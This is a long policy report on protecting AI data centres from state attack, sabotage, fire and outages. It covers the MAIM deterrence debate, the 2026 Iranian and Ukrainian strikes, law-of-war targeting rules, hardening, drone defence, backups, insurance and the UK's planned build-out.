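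In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because nuclear deterrence kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAIM works by pre-emption, and use this to answer Wildeford and Delaney's objection that AI attacks are hard to trace. They argue that a saboteur who acts first doesn't need to know whom to punish.

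Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a preventive war. He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States make its own projects harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also favour resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite, fearing that even rumours of fortification could convince a rival that it must act before the defences are ready.

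Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is the potential attacker. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, there is a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

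These figures are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them would alter the result considerably. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent. Delaney also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response.

### Which parts of a rival's AI could a state attack?

The RAND commentary also argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could spread training across many sites, hide it, or resume it elsewhere after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centres, and that states could also block the fragile AI chip supply chains for months or years.

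Figures in Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, partly support both sides. Their paper uses Epoch AI's data to list 11 frontier data centres, ten in the United States and one in China. The three largest held about 46 per cent of the computing capacity on the list. Destroying them would be a severe loss but would leave more than half of that capacity. The three centres held a smaller share of the two countries' total computing capacity, because the list omits projects with incomplete data and many smaller sites.

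The paper is mainly about AI sovereignty, which Clancy and Naugle define as how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They propose measuring it partly by dividing the computing capacity a country controls by the total available to it. A country with two units of its own and three rented abroad would score 40 per cent. The more it rents, the more easily a foreign government or supplier could cut it off.

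Clancy and Naugle map how a country builds AI power and how an adversary could reduce it. They identify accelerators, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as points where either side could intervene. A shortage of one limits the value of the others. Suppose a country has enough accelerators to use 3 GW but only 2 GW of electricity. Destroying a third of the accelerators would leave its usable capacity unchanged, provided it could redistribute the surviving ones. Cutting the electricity by 0.5 GW would reduce that capacity by a quarter. An attacker might therefore do more harm by damaging the power supply than by destroying chips.

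The paper covers direct attacks, such as drone strikes, and indirect ones through cyber operations, space, supply chains, economic pressure, diplomacy and propaganda. For example, an adversary could inflame local opposition to data centres or to the electricity and water projects they need. Lawful opposition already blocks or delays many American projects, so a foreign campaign could have some effect without any sabotage. It would be hard to tell how much of the opposition the campaign had caused.

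The paper is weak evidence about what states will do. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states will compete over it. They model which factors influence one another, but don't calculate how much damage each type of attack would cause. According to Help Net Security's summary, adversaries would turn first to cyber operations, but Clancy and Naugle don't rank the methods of attack. They also leave poisoned training data and compromised chip supplies to future work.

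### What the 2026 strikes reveal about states' motives

Iran's stated reasons for attacking Amazon were military. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, reports that Iran also accused the American military of using the data centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Kahn confirms that the American military runs some work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but does not confirm that it did so at these sites.

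*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran could attack data centres to hurt America's Gulf allies, make them use up scarce air-defence missiles and impose economic costs on its enemies. A data centre need not be important for AI research to serve these aims.

Retaliation was another motive. According to Lawfare, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March in response to the Iranian strikes. Ukraine also described its attacks on Yandex as retaliation. Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres first, even though the vulnerability of its own might have deterred it.

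A state might also attack a data centre to enforce a treaty, although none has yet done so. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2023 article by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposed an international halt to frontier AI development, with member states willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Such an attack might have wider support than one country's attempt to stop a rival, but it would still risk war if the violator had nuclear weapons.

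The strikes support one part of the MAIM argument, because they confirm that states are able and willing to disable large commercial data centres. The threat of further attacks may also affect construction. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Stargate project in the UAE, which Iran threatened but did not hit, is reportedly under review, and that the cost of insuring such sites in the region has risen.

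These attacks are much weaker evidence that China or the United States would attack the other's AI projects in peacetime. Iran struck an American company's property in third countries, and Yandex was years behind the leading AI developers. All the attackers were already at war, so they had already accepted much of the risk of escalation. Ukraine struck Russia, a nuclear power, without provoking a nuclear response, but the two countries had been at full-scale war for more than four years. Nobody has yet attacked a leading AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence.

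### When a data centre becomes a military objective

The United Nations Charter generally forbids states from using force but allows self-defence against an armed attack. Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict governs how states fight, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, and that sabotaging it could be a form of self-defence. This is a strategic argument more than an accepted legal one, because training a model is not an armed attack. Some states claim a right to act before an imminent attack, but they would have to show that one was coming, which is difficult if the model is unfinished and its owner's intentions are unknown.

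*Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by the American online law forum Just Security, explains the rules that apply during a war. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the main targeting rules, but customary international law binds them to similar ones. An object is civilian unless its nature, location, purpose or use makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

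For a commercial data centre, the first part usually depends on what the armed forces do there now or plan to do. Processing intelligence or running military AI would count. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building must serve the armed forces. The second part depends on what the attacker would gain. A data centre that an army once used to train a model but no longer uses would not qualify.

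The prevailing view is that an attacker unsure of an object's status must treat it as civilian. Iran therefore had to establish the Bahrain site's role before attacking it, so Fars's explanation of the strike is a poor defence. Military use of the three Amazon sites remains unproven, and Just Security notes that the United States normally requires cloud contractors to keep its military data on American territory or bases.

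In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) say the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, but that there is too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran. Just Security is more cautious about the Iranian strikes, saying the judgement depends on how the sites were used and how much doubt Iran had. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) also accepts that a commercial data centre supporting military AI may sometimes qualify as a military objective.

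### A cloud site shared by hospitals and armed forces

An army might run targeting software in a commercial data centre that also holds hospitals' patient records. *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, points out that "dual-use", a common term for such sites, is not a legal category. An object is either civilian or a military objective. Under the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective if the army's use of it meets both parts of the test.

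Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Lawyers disagree about whether the hospitals' servers count as civilian objects when they are in the same building as the army's.

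| View | Do the hospitals' servers count as civilian harm? | Consequence for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **United States and Israel** | No, if the attacker can't damage the military part without damaging the rest | The attacker weighs harm to people and to other civilian property, but not damage to these servers |
| **International Committee of the Red Cross** | Yes, if the attacker can identify them as purely civilian | The attacker must weigh the damage and use a narrower method if one is feasible |
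| **Moffet and Travers** | Yes, along with the loss of the services they support | A physical attack would generally be unlawful, because it can't single out the military servers |

The first two rows follow Just Security's account. The narrower method might be a cyber operation that blocks only the army's access. If the army's servers were in a separate hall, the attacker might also be able to hit only that hall, although fire and water could still reach the other halls.

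The choice between the first two views affects the protection of property more than the protection of patients. Just Security explains that under both, the attacker must consider the deaths and injuries it can expect the attack to cause indirectly. If doctors could not see a patient's allergies and gave a fatal drug, the death would count as civilian harm even if the damage to the server did not. Such harm is hard to predict. The failure of two London hospitals' data centres in the 2022 heatwave led to one known case of moderate harm, but a wartime attack that affected many hospitals while they were treating the wounded could do far more.

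Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an object. If data is not an object, erasing a million patient records would not in itself count as damage, but any resulting deaths would.

Backups affect both the military advantage of destroying a data centre and the harm to civilians. If an army using the site can continue its work elsewhere within minutes, destroying it offers little military advantage. If hospitals that rely on it can do the same, fewer patients will suffer. The legal judgement is hardest when neither has a backup, because the military gain and the civilian harm may both be large, and no formula determines how much harm is excessive.

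SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, believes that data centres should not be lawful targets. But it also urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming so, which implies that military use could change their status. Past wars give little reason to expect that states would spare them. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin write that most accounts trace the targeting of dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and militaries, to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electrical infrastructure and bridges. Their data on American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018 cover a wide range of dual-use objects, and their research on the ground describes the harm to civilians.

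Moffet and Travers argue that states have a duty to keep military computing physically separate from civilian data centres, just as they must not put a munitions factory in a residential area. Separation would allow an enemy to attack the army's computers without destroying those used by hospitals. But armed forces turned to commercial clouds because their own servers couldn't process all the data they collect. Separate military sites would need enough capacity to process that data even if an enemy destroyed one of them.

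## Protecting data centres and recovering from their loss

Operators can choose safer places to build, keep attackers out, contain damage, move work to other sites and replace what they lose. Companies that run AI services can rely heavily on copies at distant sites, which saved most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf. A company training a frontier model depends more on protecting the original site, because it can't quickly find another cluster of the same size.

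### Where to build

The strongest protection against drones and missiles is to build data centres beyond their range. Distance does nothing against hackers and little against local saboteurs, and it can slow the service for users near the threat. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats where to build as a question of which equipment and workloads can go in which countries, and on what conditions. For example, a company might answer users' questions from sites in the Gulf but train its most valuable models elsewhere.

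A data centre beside a military base may be damaged in attacks on the base, and one in a city endangers residents if it burns. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) argues that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the risks civilians face in a war. But remote land can have other hazards. *Insuring AI* (2026), by the reinsurer Swiss Re, estimates that about 40 per cent of existing and planned American capacity could be in areas with at least three tornado days a year. Developers increasingly build in these areas because they need land and renewable power.

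Since the Iranian attacks, the United Arab Emirates has reconsidered its largest AI project, a planned 5 GW campus covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which draws on six unnamed people, reports that the project will now probably be a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground, and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and is likely to include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

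The first phase, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster, should continue on the original site with some added protection. G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. The report of a review is credible because the sources included an American official and a Western diplomat. But the new plan may not be final, and its effect on cost and timing is unknown.

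Spreading 5 GW evenly over ten sites would limit the direct damage from a strike on one of them to about a tenth of the total. But all ten would still be within range of Iranian drones, and each would need its own defences. If the original campus were square, it would need about 20 kilometres of fence, while ten smaller squares with the same total area would need about 64.

### One large campus or several smaller ones

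Large campuses are cheaper to build and run because the buildings can share a substation, cooling plant, engineers and guards. They also suit training, because messages already take much longer to travel between buildings than within a rack, and greater distances add to the delay. A developer may find it easier to get one very large grid connection than several smaller ones in places with fast fibre links.

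Answering users' questions is easier to spread across sites because each request needs only a small part of a cluster. Dispersal limits what a single strike can interrupt, but Carnegie Mellon University points out that moving computation to more sites near users could enlarge the attack surface. Small sites may also have fewer guards and engineers than a large campus.

A UN adviser interviewed for Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) thinks the drone strikes in Ukraine should make Europe rethink where it builds, and wants construction of the continent's "AI factories" to slow down. A delay would give designers time to include protection that is hard to add later, but it would also postpone the sites' services. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) instead proposes a federal framework that would both make building easier and update security.

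Many who want the Gulf projects to continue would profit from them. G42 said its "conviction has only deepened", according to The Next Web. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, has seen no slowdown in demand. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, also says its projects are on track, and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. These statements are good evidence that the companies intend to keep building, but weak evidence that the sites will be safe.

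Analysts, as well as the builders, make the economic case for the region. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* attributed the region's prewar appeal to available power and capital, government support and close ties to the United States. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* argues that these fundamentals have not changed. But an adviser to data centre operators in the region told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were going ahead almost as before, while others preferred to wait. In Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026), investors and analysts expected Europe to benefit as businesses stored data in more places.

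### Hardened and underground buildings

Thick walls, blast-proof panels and barriers around equipment protect against gunfire, small explosions and flying debris. They may also limit the damage from a small drone, but a large missile could still break through. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that hardening adds an estimated 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre.

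The dollar cost of hardening depends on whether that percentage includes the computers. Jabbour cites an average American construction cost of $11.7 million per MW, or $11.7 billion for 1 GW. If the percentage applies only to construction, hardening would add about $590 million to $820 million. If it applies to the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a complete site, hardening would add $2.2 billion to $3.1 billion. At the lower cost, hardening that prevented an attack from causing $10 billion of damage would pay for itself if the chance of that attack over the site's life was above roughly 6 to 8 per cent.

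Chillers and transformers are harder to protect because they usually stand outside the building. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some Russian operators had started strengthening defences around such equipment before Ukraine's October strikes. A decree from late August lets the Russian government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operator fails to protect it adequately. The decree gives companies a strong reason to spend money on protection, but it doesn't provide air defences.

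An underground hall can survive attacks that would destroy an ordinary building. It still depends on power lines, cables and cooling equipment at the surface, so an attacker could stop the work without reaching the chips. But the chips would probably survive, and repairs would be cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as building above ground, which is a serious disadvantage when new accelerators appear every year or two.

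### Detecting and stopping drones

Operators can detect drones with radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers. They need several types of sensor because each misses some drones. A radio receiver, for example, may not detect a drone that follows a programmed route without transmitting. A warning gives staff time to take shelter, but often very little. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in 100 seconds.

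In the United States, it is still a federal crime for a private company to jam, disable or otherwise interfere with a drone in flight, even over its own site, according to *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act* by the consultancy Guidepost Solutions. These limits exist partly because jamming can disrupt other radio users and a falling drone can hurt people.

Congress extended counter-drone powers to state and local police in December 2025. The FCC, the American communications regulator, says trained officers may now disable or seize drones that pose a credible threat to places such as critical infrastructure. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* describes two levels of authority. Officers at the lower level may track drones and warn their operators. Only officers trained in person at an FBI centre may stop a drone, even in an emergency. A data centre therefore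 needs an agreement with a qualified police force, and officers not already nearby would probably arrive too late.

CBS News reports that a Senate bill would give some private infrastructure operators limited powers to stop drones under federal oversight. European governments are considering a similar change because officials fear that drones could cut power to millions of people, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). These powers would help most against small commercial drones. Jamming may not stop a military drone that navigates without radio signals, and shooting one down leaves burning debris.

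Governments are responsible for defending data centres against missiles and large drones. CSIS points out that technology companies have no air defences of their own. It wants the US government to share more intelligence with them and to declare that it would treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. This declaration might deter a state in peacetime, but it would probably have done little in March 2026, because the United States was already bombing Iran when Iran struck Amazon's data centres.

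### Separating control systems and joining security teams

Separating OT from the office network prevents a stolen office password from giving an attacker direct access to the pumps. A firewall between the networks allows only the traffic that the site needs. A one-way link is stricter, because its hardware lets temperature readings out but no commands in. Remote engineers can log in through a closely monitored intermediate machine.

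Separation costs money and slows maintenance, so operators are often tempted to add connections. Swiss Re finds that power, cooling and security systems are increasingly connected to the internet, which gives attackers new ways in. Even with complete separation, a dishonest employee can use the controls directly, and a contractor can bring in an infected laptop or memory stick, so operators still need safety devices that work independently of the control computers.

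Guards and network engineers often work in separate teams, and each may see only part of an attack. For example, someone might log in to a contractor's account from a workstation inside the building an hour after door records show the contractor leaving. Neither team would notice anything unusual in its own records, but a joint team that compared them would see that somebody else was using the account.

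Joint teams need little new equipment, but they do need shared records and staff who understand both fields. An insider on such a team may have access to both sets of protections. The argument for joint teams rests more on examples like this than on measured reductions in attacks.

Companies should rehearse worst-case scenarios, according to advice reported by Bloomberg Government. A useful exercise might combine a drone alarm with a cooling failure, so that staff have to protect people and machines at once. It could also help prevent mistakes like Google's misrouting of traffic during the 2022 heatwave.

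### Containing fire and water

Fire is a relatively rare cause of damage in data centres but an expensive one. Swiss Re cites a 15-year study by the property insurer FM in which fire accounted for 10.9 per cent of loss events and 42.3 per cent of the cost. The average fire therefore cost about six times as much as the average non-fire event. FM's 2026 guidance recommends walls that resist fire for two hours instead of one, along with better sprinklers. Such walls help whether the fire starts with a drone, an arsonist or a faulty battery.

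Two hours may not be enough, because the South Korean data centre fire took about 22 hours to put out. Sprinklers can control a fire sooner, but water ruins electronics. Liquids caused nearly 24 per cent of the losses in FM's study, and some of those losses came from leaks in new cooling systems. Dividing the site into separate halls, each with its own power and cooling, limits the spread of fire and water but requires more equipment than one shared system.

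Protection against one problem can make another worse. Batteries inside server racks smooth the power swings of a training run, but they also put a fire hazard next to the accelerators. On-site power stations reduce dependence on long power lines that saboteurs can reach, but they also bring fuel and large machines onto the campus, which an attacker could damage. Swiss Re cites reports that about 30 per cent of planned American data-centre capacity could have on-site power stations.

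### How much protection backups give

If one site fails despite these measures, a copy elsewhere can take over. Suppose a company runs a copy of its service at each of three sites, and each site has a 0.01 probability of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same month is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one event, such as a regional war, could disable all three, and that its probability is *c* = 0.001. The company loses everything if the shared event happens, or if it doesn't happen but all three sites fail independently. The total probability is

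*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001

This is roughly one in a thousand, about 1,000 times the first answer, and the shared event accounts for nearly all of it. Adding another nearby site barely helps, whereas moving one site beyond the event's reach helps a great deal:

| Where the copies are | Chance of losing all, if failures are independent | Chance of losing all, with the shared event |
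|---|---|---|
| **Two nearby sites** | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| **Three nearby sites** | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| **Four nearby sites** | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| **Two nearby sites and one distant site** | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 91,000 |

In a war, the probability of the shared event, and so of all three nearby sites failing together, might rise to one in ten. If one of the sites were moved far away, the probability of all three failing together would be about one in 1,000.

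These probabilities are invented. Distance also doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. Yandex's data centres were in different regions but within range of the same drones. A faulty update or a stolen administrator's password can affect sites on several continents, and automatic copying can spread a deletion to every copy. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping one copy offline, or in a form that nobody can change for a set period.

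Distant copies are also slightly out of date. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes 1 millisecond to a site 100 kilometres away and 50 milliseconds to one 5,000 kilometres away. A bank that waited for a distant site to confirm every change would slow its systems noticeably. Most companies let the distant copy lag, so they could lose the last few seconds or minutes of data in a sudden strike.

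### Why a service can move but a training run may have to wait

An AI service can move to a second data centre quickly because its essential parts are easy to copy. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes. If the second site already has the model and recent customer data, the company mainly has to redirect its users and check that everything works. This can take minutes or hours, provided the second site has enough free accelerators. It may not have enough if many customers leave the same region at once.

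A company can also move a training run's data quickly. A checkpoint holds the weights and the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. To resume training, the company would then need another cluster of perhaps half a million accelerators, with enough power and cooling to run them.

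Few such clusters exist, and their owners rarely leave them idle. Keeping a spare gigawatt site ready would cost about $44 billion. A developer that owned several large sites could take accelerators from its customers or from other research, but it would lose revenue or slow that research. It could also continue on a smaller cluster. If 60 days of training remained and only a quarter of the accelerators were available, the work would take at least 240 days. Some training methods exchange results less often, so they can use several distant sites, but they still need enough accelerators in total.

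### When data may not leave the country

Laws that keep data in one country can prevent companies from storing a copy abroad, which is the most effective kind of backup. After the March strikes, an insurance platform in the UAE wanted to move its work temporarily to another AWS region. Jabbour notes that it first needed approval from regulators, because local rules require companies to store insurance data in the country. Under such rules, a company in a small country may have nowhere to store a copy that the same attack couldn't reach.

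These laws also have good reasons behind them, because a foreign court or government could demand access to data on its territory or cut the owner off during a dispute. Storing encrypted copies abroad and keeping the keys at home reduces the risk from access demands and preserves the data if the original site burns. But it doesn't keep the service running after a fire, because the foreign machines need the keys to work on the data.

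Jabbour suggests temporary "emergency data mobility" during defined crises. This would need advance preparation, because permission to move data is useless once the only copy has been destroyed. Regulators could approve the destination and the data it may hold before an attack, and companies could test the move. Ukraine relaxed its data restrictions shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and CSIS says that moving data to clouds inside and outside the country helped it to fight.

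### Spare transformers and accelerators

Spares matter most for large transformers, because new ones take a long time to arrive. If the $30 billion of computing hardware at a 1 GW site has a useful life of five years, it loses about $115 million in value every week it sits idle. The average American wait for a power transformer, 128 weeks, would use up almost half of the hardware's useful life.

Most transformer failures would idle only part of a site, but even then a spare could pay for itself within weeks. The spare has to match the site's voltage and power needs, and it should be stored far enough away to survive an attack that destroys the original. Moving it also takes planning, because it can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Neighbouring operators could share the cost of a spare, but it would help only one of them if an attacker hit several.

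Holding large numbers of spare accelerators makes less economic sense. A 10 per cent reserve would cost about $3 billion per gigawatt, and the chips would lose value as better ones appeared. Operators keep some spares for routine failures, but for a major loss they would do better to arrange in advance to rent capacity from another company or divert deliveries from a site still under construction.

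A shortage of materials could delay repairs at many sites at once. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign policy think tank FPRI, warns that a disruption in copper, transformer steel or optical components would slow civilian computing and military projects. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, recommends that governments identify the components that come from China and move their production to more trusted places. Moving production would reduce the risks of tampering and of an export ban, but building new factories takes years.

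Rebuilding in the same place may also expose the new equipment to another attack. Fattah and colleagues report that satellite images from July 2026 showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles.

### What insurance covers

Insurance helps pay for rebuilding, but ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners need separate war cover, which has become scarce in the Gulf. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, reports figures from an executive at Aon, a broker that arranges such policies. A policy covering $100 million of damage from war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in April 2026. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the old premium would pay for one total loss every 400 years, and the new one for a total loss every 20 years.

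The most insurance that an owner could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million, which would cover only a third of 1 per cent of the UAE campus's $30 billion first phase. CSIS suggests that the American government could act as a backup insurer if private insurers don't cover war damage. This could keep services running, but cheap public insurance might also encourage companies to build in dangerous places. The government could reduce this problem by requiring insured companies to keep distant backups and harden their buildings.

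Large campuses are hard to insure even in peacetime. Snape reports in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* that Munich Re offers up to about $250 million for one construction project, so $10 billion of cover takes 40 or more insurers. The broker Willis estimates that the whole market can offer at most $15 billion, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* expects some sites to be worth $20 billion to $30 billion, and expects their owners to bear much of the risk of outages and computer damage themselves.

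Willis also says that many companies buy more cover than they need. Insurers prefer to cover the largest loss they consider likely, while lenders often want cover for the full value. An estimate based on accidents may assume that only one building burns. Swiss Re warns that a tornado could hit several buildings and cause a loss larger than such an estimate. A group of drones could do the same. One event could also lead to claims under separate policies for the building, the equipment and the power plant.

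Cyber attacks cause different disputes because the insurer may have to establish who was responsible.

| Loss | Usual position | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone or missile damage in a war** | Ordinary policies exclude it | Whether the owner can buy enough war cover |
| **Cyber attack by a state** | Cyber policies broadly exclude war | Whether anyone can prove a state's involvement |
| **Outage caused by damage to a supplier or power line** | Some policies cover it | How directly the damaged business must supply the site |
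| **Shutdown to prevent overheating** | Depends on the wording | Whether a loss of function counts as physical damage |

The last two rows draw on *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* by McGuireWoods, a law firm that represents policyholders and therefore favours broad readings of their cover. Policyholders have won at least one major case. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* describes how a New Jersey court refused to let insurers use a war exclusion against the drug company Merck. Merck had claimed $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, malware that the American and British governments attributed to Russia.

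Some insurers now offer clearer terms for cyber attacks linked to war. Reinsurance News reports that the Lloyd's of London insurance market has approved a policy wording that explicitly covers some of these attacks, up to a set limit. This makes a claim less likely to depend on identifying the attacker, but a single attack on many customers could exhaust the limit.

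## The UK build-out: sites, threats and rules

The UK government expects the country to need about three times its current data centre capacity by 2030. In September 2024 it made data centres part of the UK's critical national infrastructure (CNI), the category for assets whose loss would seriously harm the country. But no law yet sets minimum security standards for them. A Bill that would do so was close to passing in early December 2026, though it deals mainly with computer networks and much less with fire, drones or intruders.

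### From two gigawatts to six

*Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, reports that the UK has about 2 GW of data centre capacity and that the government estimates it will need about 6 GW in 2030. The existing total is modest by frontier AI standards, since Amazon's New Carlisle campus in the United States can draw about 1.2 GW on its own.

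It is unclear what the 6 GW includes. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) gives the same figure for AI data centres alone. If that is right, and most of the existing 2 GW serves ordinary computing, the total for 2030 would be closer to 8 GW.

The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and central Scotland. Each is meant to support data centres of more than 500 MW, and developers there get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. Eight 500 MW campuses would close the 4 GW gap between today's capacity and the lower reading of the target.

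Large sites employ few people for their size. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus at Blyth, in Northumberland, could have up to ten data centres but only 400 permanent jobs on site. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so if everyone worked shifts, only about 80 people would be there at once, or eight per building. A small workforce means fewer potential insiders, but it also means that the site depends heavily on automatic and remote controls and that few people are on hand to notice an intruder or deal with a fire.

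HM Treasury argues that the UK can't rely entirely on computing abroad for the health service, defence and other critical services. More capacity at home would protect the country if a foreign government or supplier cut off access, but it would not replace distant backups.

### What one incident could take out

Most British data centres are in or near London, close to the main fibre routes and to the banks and other businesses that use them. Neighbouring sites can have separate guards and generators but still depend on the same substation or cable route, or face the same weather. The heatwave of July 2022 disrupted Google, Oracle and a London hospital trust on the same day.

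The growth zones will spread capacity around the country, so fewer sites will share the same local hazards. But each new campus will be far larger than a typical British data centre. The UK has several hundred data centres, so they average only a few megawatts each. A single 500 MW campus would equal a quarter of the country's present capacity, or a twelfth of 6 GW.

A data centre's power use is a poor guide to the harm an outage would cause. A 500 MW campus that trains models could stop without the public noticing, though its owner would lose a lot of money, whereas a 5 MW site in London might process payments or connect hundreds of networks. The new campuses increase the amount of expensive hardware that one attack could destroy, but the risk to everyday services remains greatest where older, smaller sites are concentrated.

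Ownership is concentrated too, which increases the harm that one stolen administrator password could do. According to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity. The paper reports that 28 per cent of British businesses, and 62 per cent of large ones, rely on data centre services.

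### The North Hyde substation fire

Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. About 70,000 homes and businesses lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed for most of the next day. Counter-terrorism police investigated but found no evidence of sabotage. The National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's electricity system, concluded that moisture had probably got into an insulating part of the transformer. A test in 2018 had found signs of moisture, but National Grid, which owns the substation, had not replaced the part.

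Data centres in the area switched to batteries and generators, and no major cloud or internet outage followed. Heathrow was connected to two other substations, both working, but it took hours to rearrange the airport's internal electricity network to use them. Whether the backup could take over automatically mattered more than how many supplies each site had.

The fire is good evidence that ordinary British data centres can survive losing a substation for several hours. It is weaker evidence about an outage lasting days, when generators would need more diesel, or about AI campuses without backup power for their GPUs.

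### When large campuses leave the grid together

In July 2026 the American grid operator PJM suddenly lost 3.8 per cent of its demand when data centres switched to backup power. Britain's grid is much smaller, with an average demand of roughly 30 GW. Losing the same share there would mean a drop of about 1,140 MW, a little more than two 500 MW campuses use at full power. On a summer night, when demand can fall below 20 GW, the drop could be less than 760 MW.

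Britain's grid operator already prepares for a sudden surplus of electricity, because the undersea cables to Norway and Denmark can each carry up to 1.4 GW and one could fail while exporting. It should therefore be able to manage the loss of one or two campuses. The greater danger is that one voltage dip could cause several campuses with similar equipment to stop drawing grid power at once, creating a larger surplus than the operator has prepared for.

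Data centres use about 2.5 per cent of the UK's electricity, and Clark and colleagues report that the sector's consumption is expected to quadruple by 2030. If the country's total consumption stayed the same, the share would reach 10 per cent. Requirements to stay connected to the grid during brief voltage dips are much easier to meet when a campus is being built than afterwards.

### How likely is a terrorist attack?

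The reinsurer Pool Re rates the terrorist threat to British data centres with the probability yardstick that government intelligence analysts use, which assigns a percentage range to each phrase describing likelihood.

| Pool Re's judgement about the UK | Phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Terrorists could intend to attack data centres** | Realistic possibility | 40–54% |
| **They could be capable of a sophisticated attack, for example with explosives** | Realistic possibility | 40–54% |
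| **Any attack would come from one person or a small cell using simple methods** | Highly likely | 76–90% |
| **Any attack would aim mainly at the site, not the people in it** | Almost certain | Over 90% |
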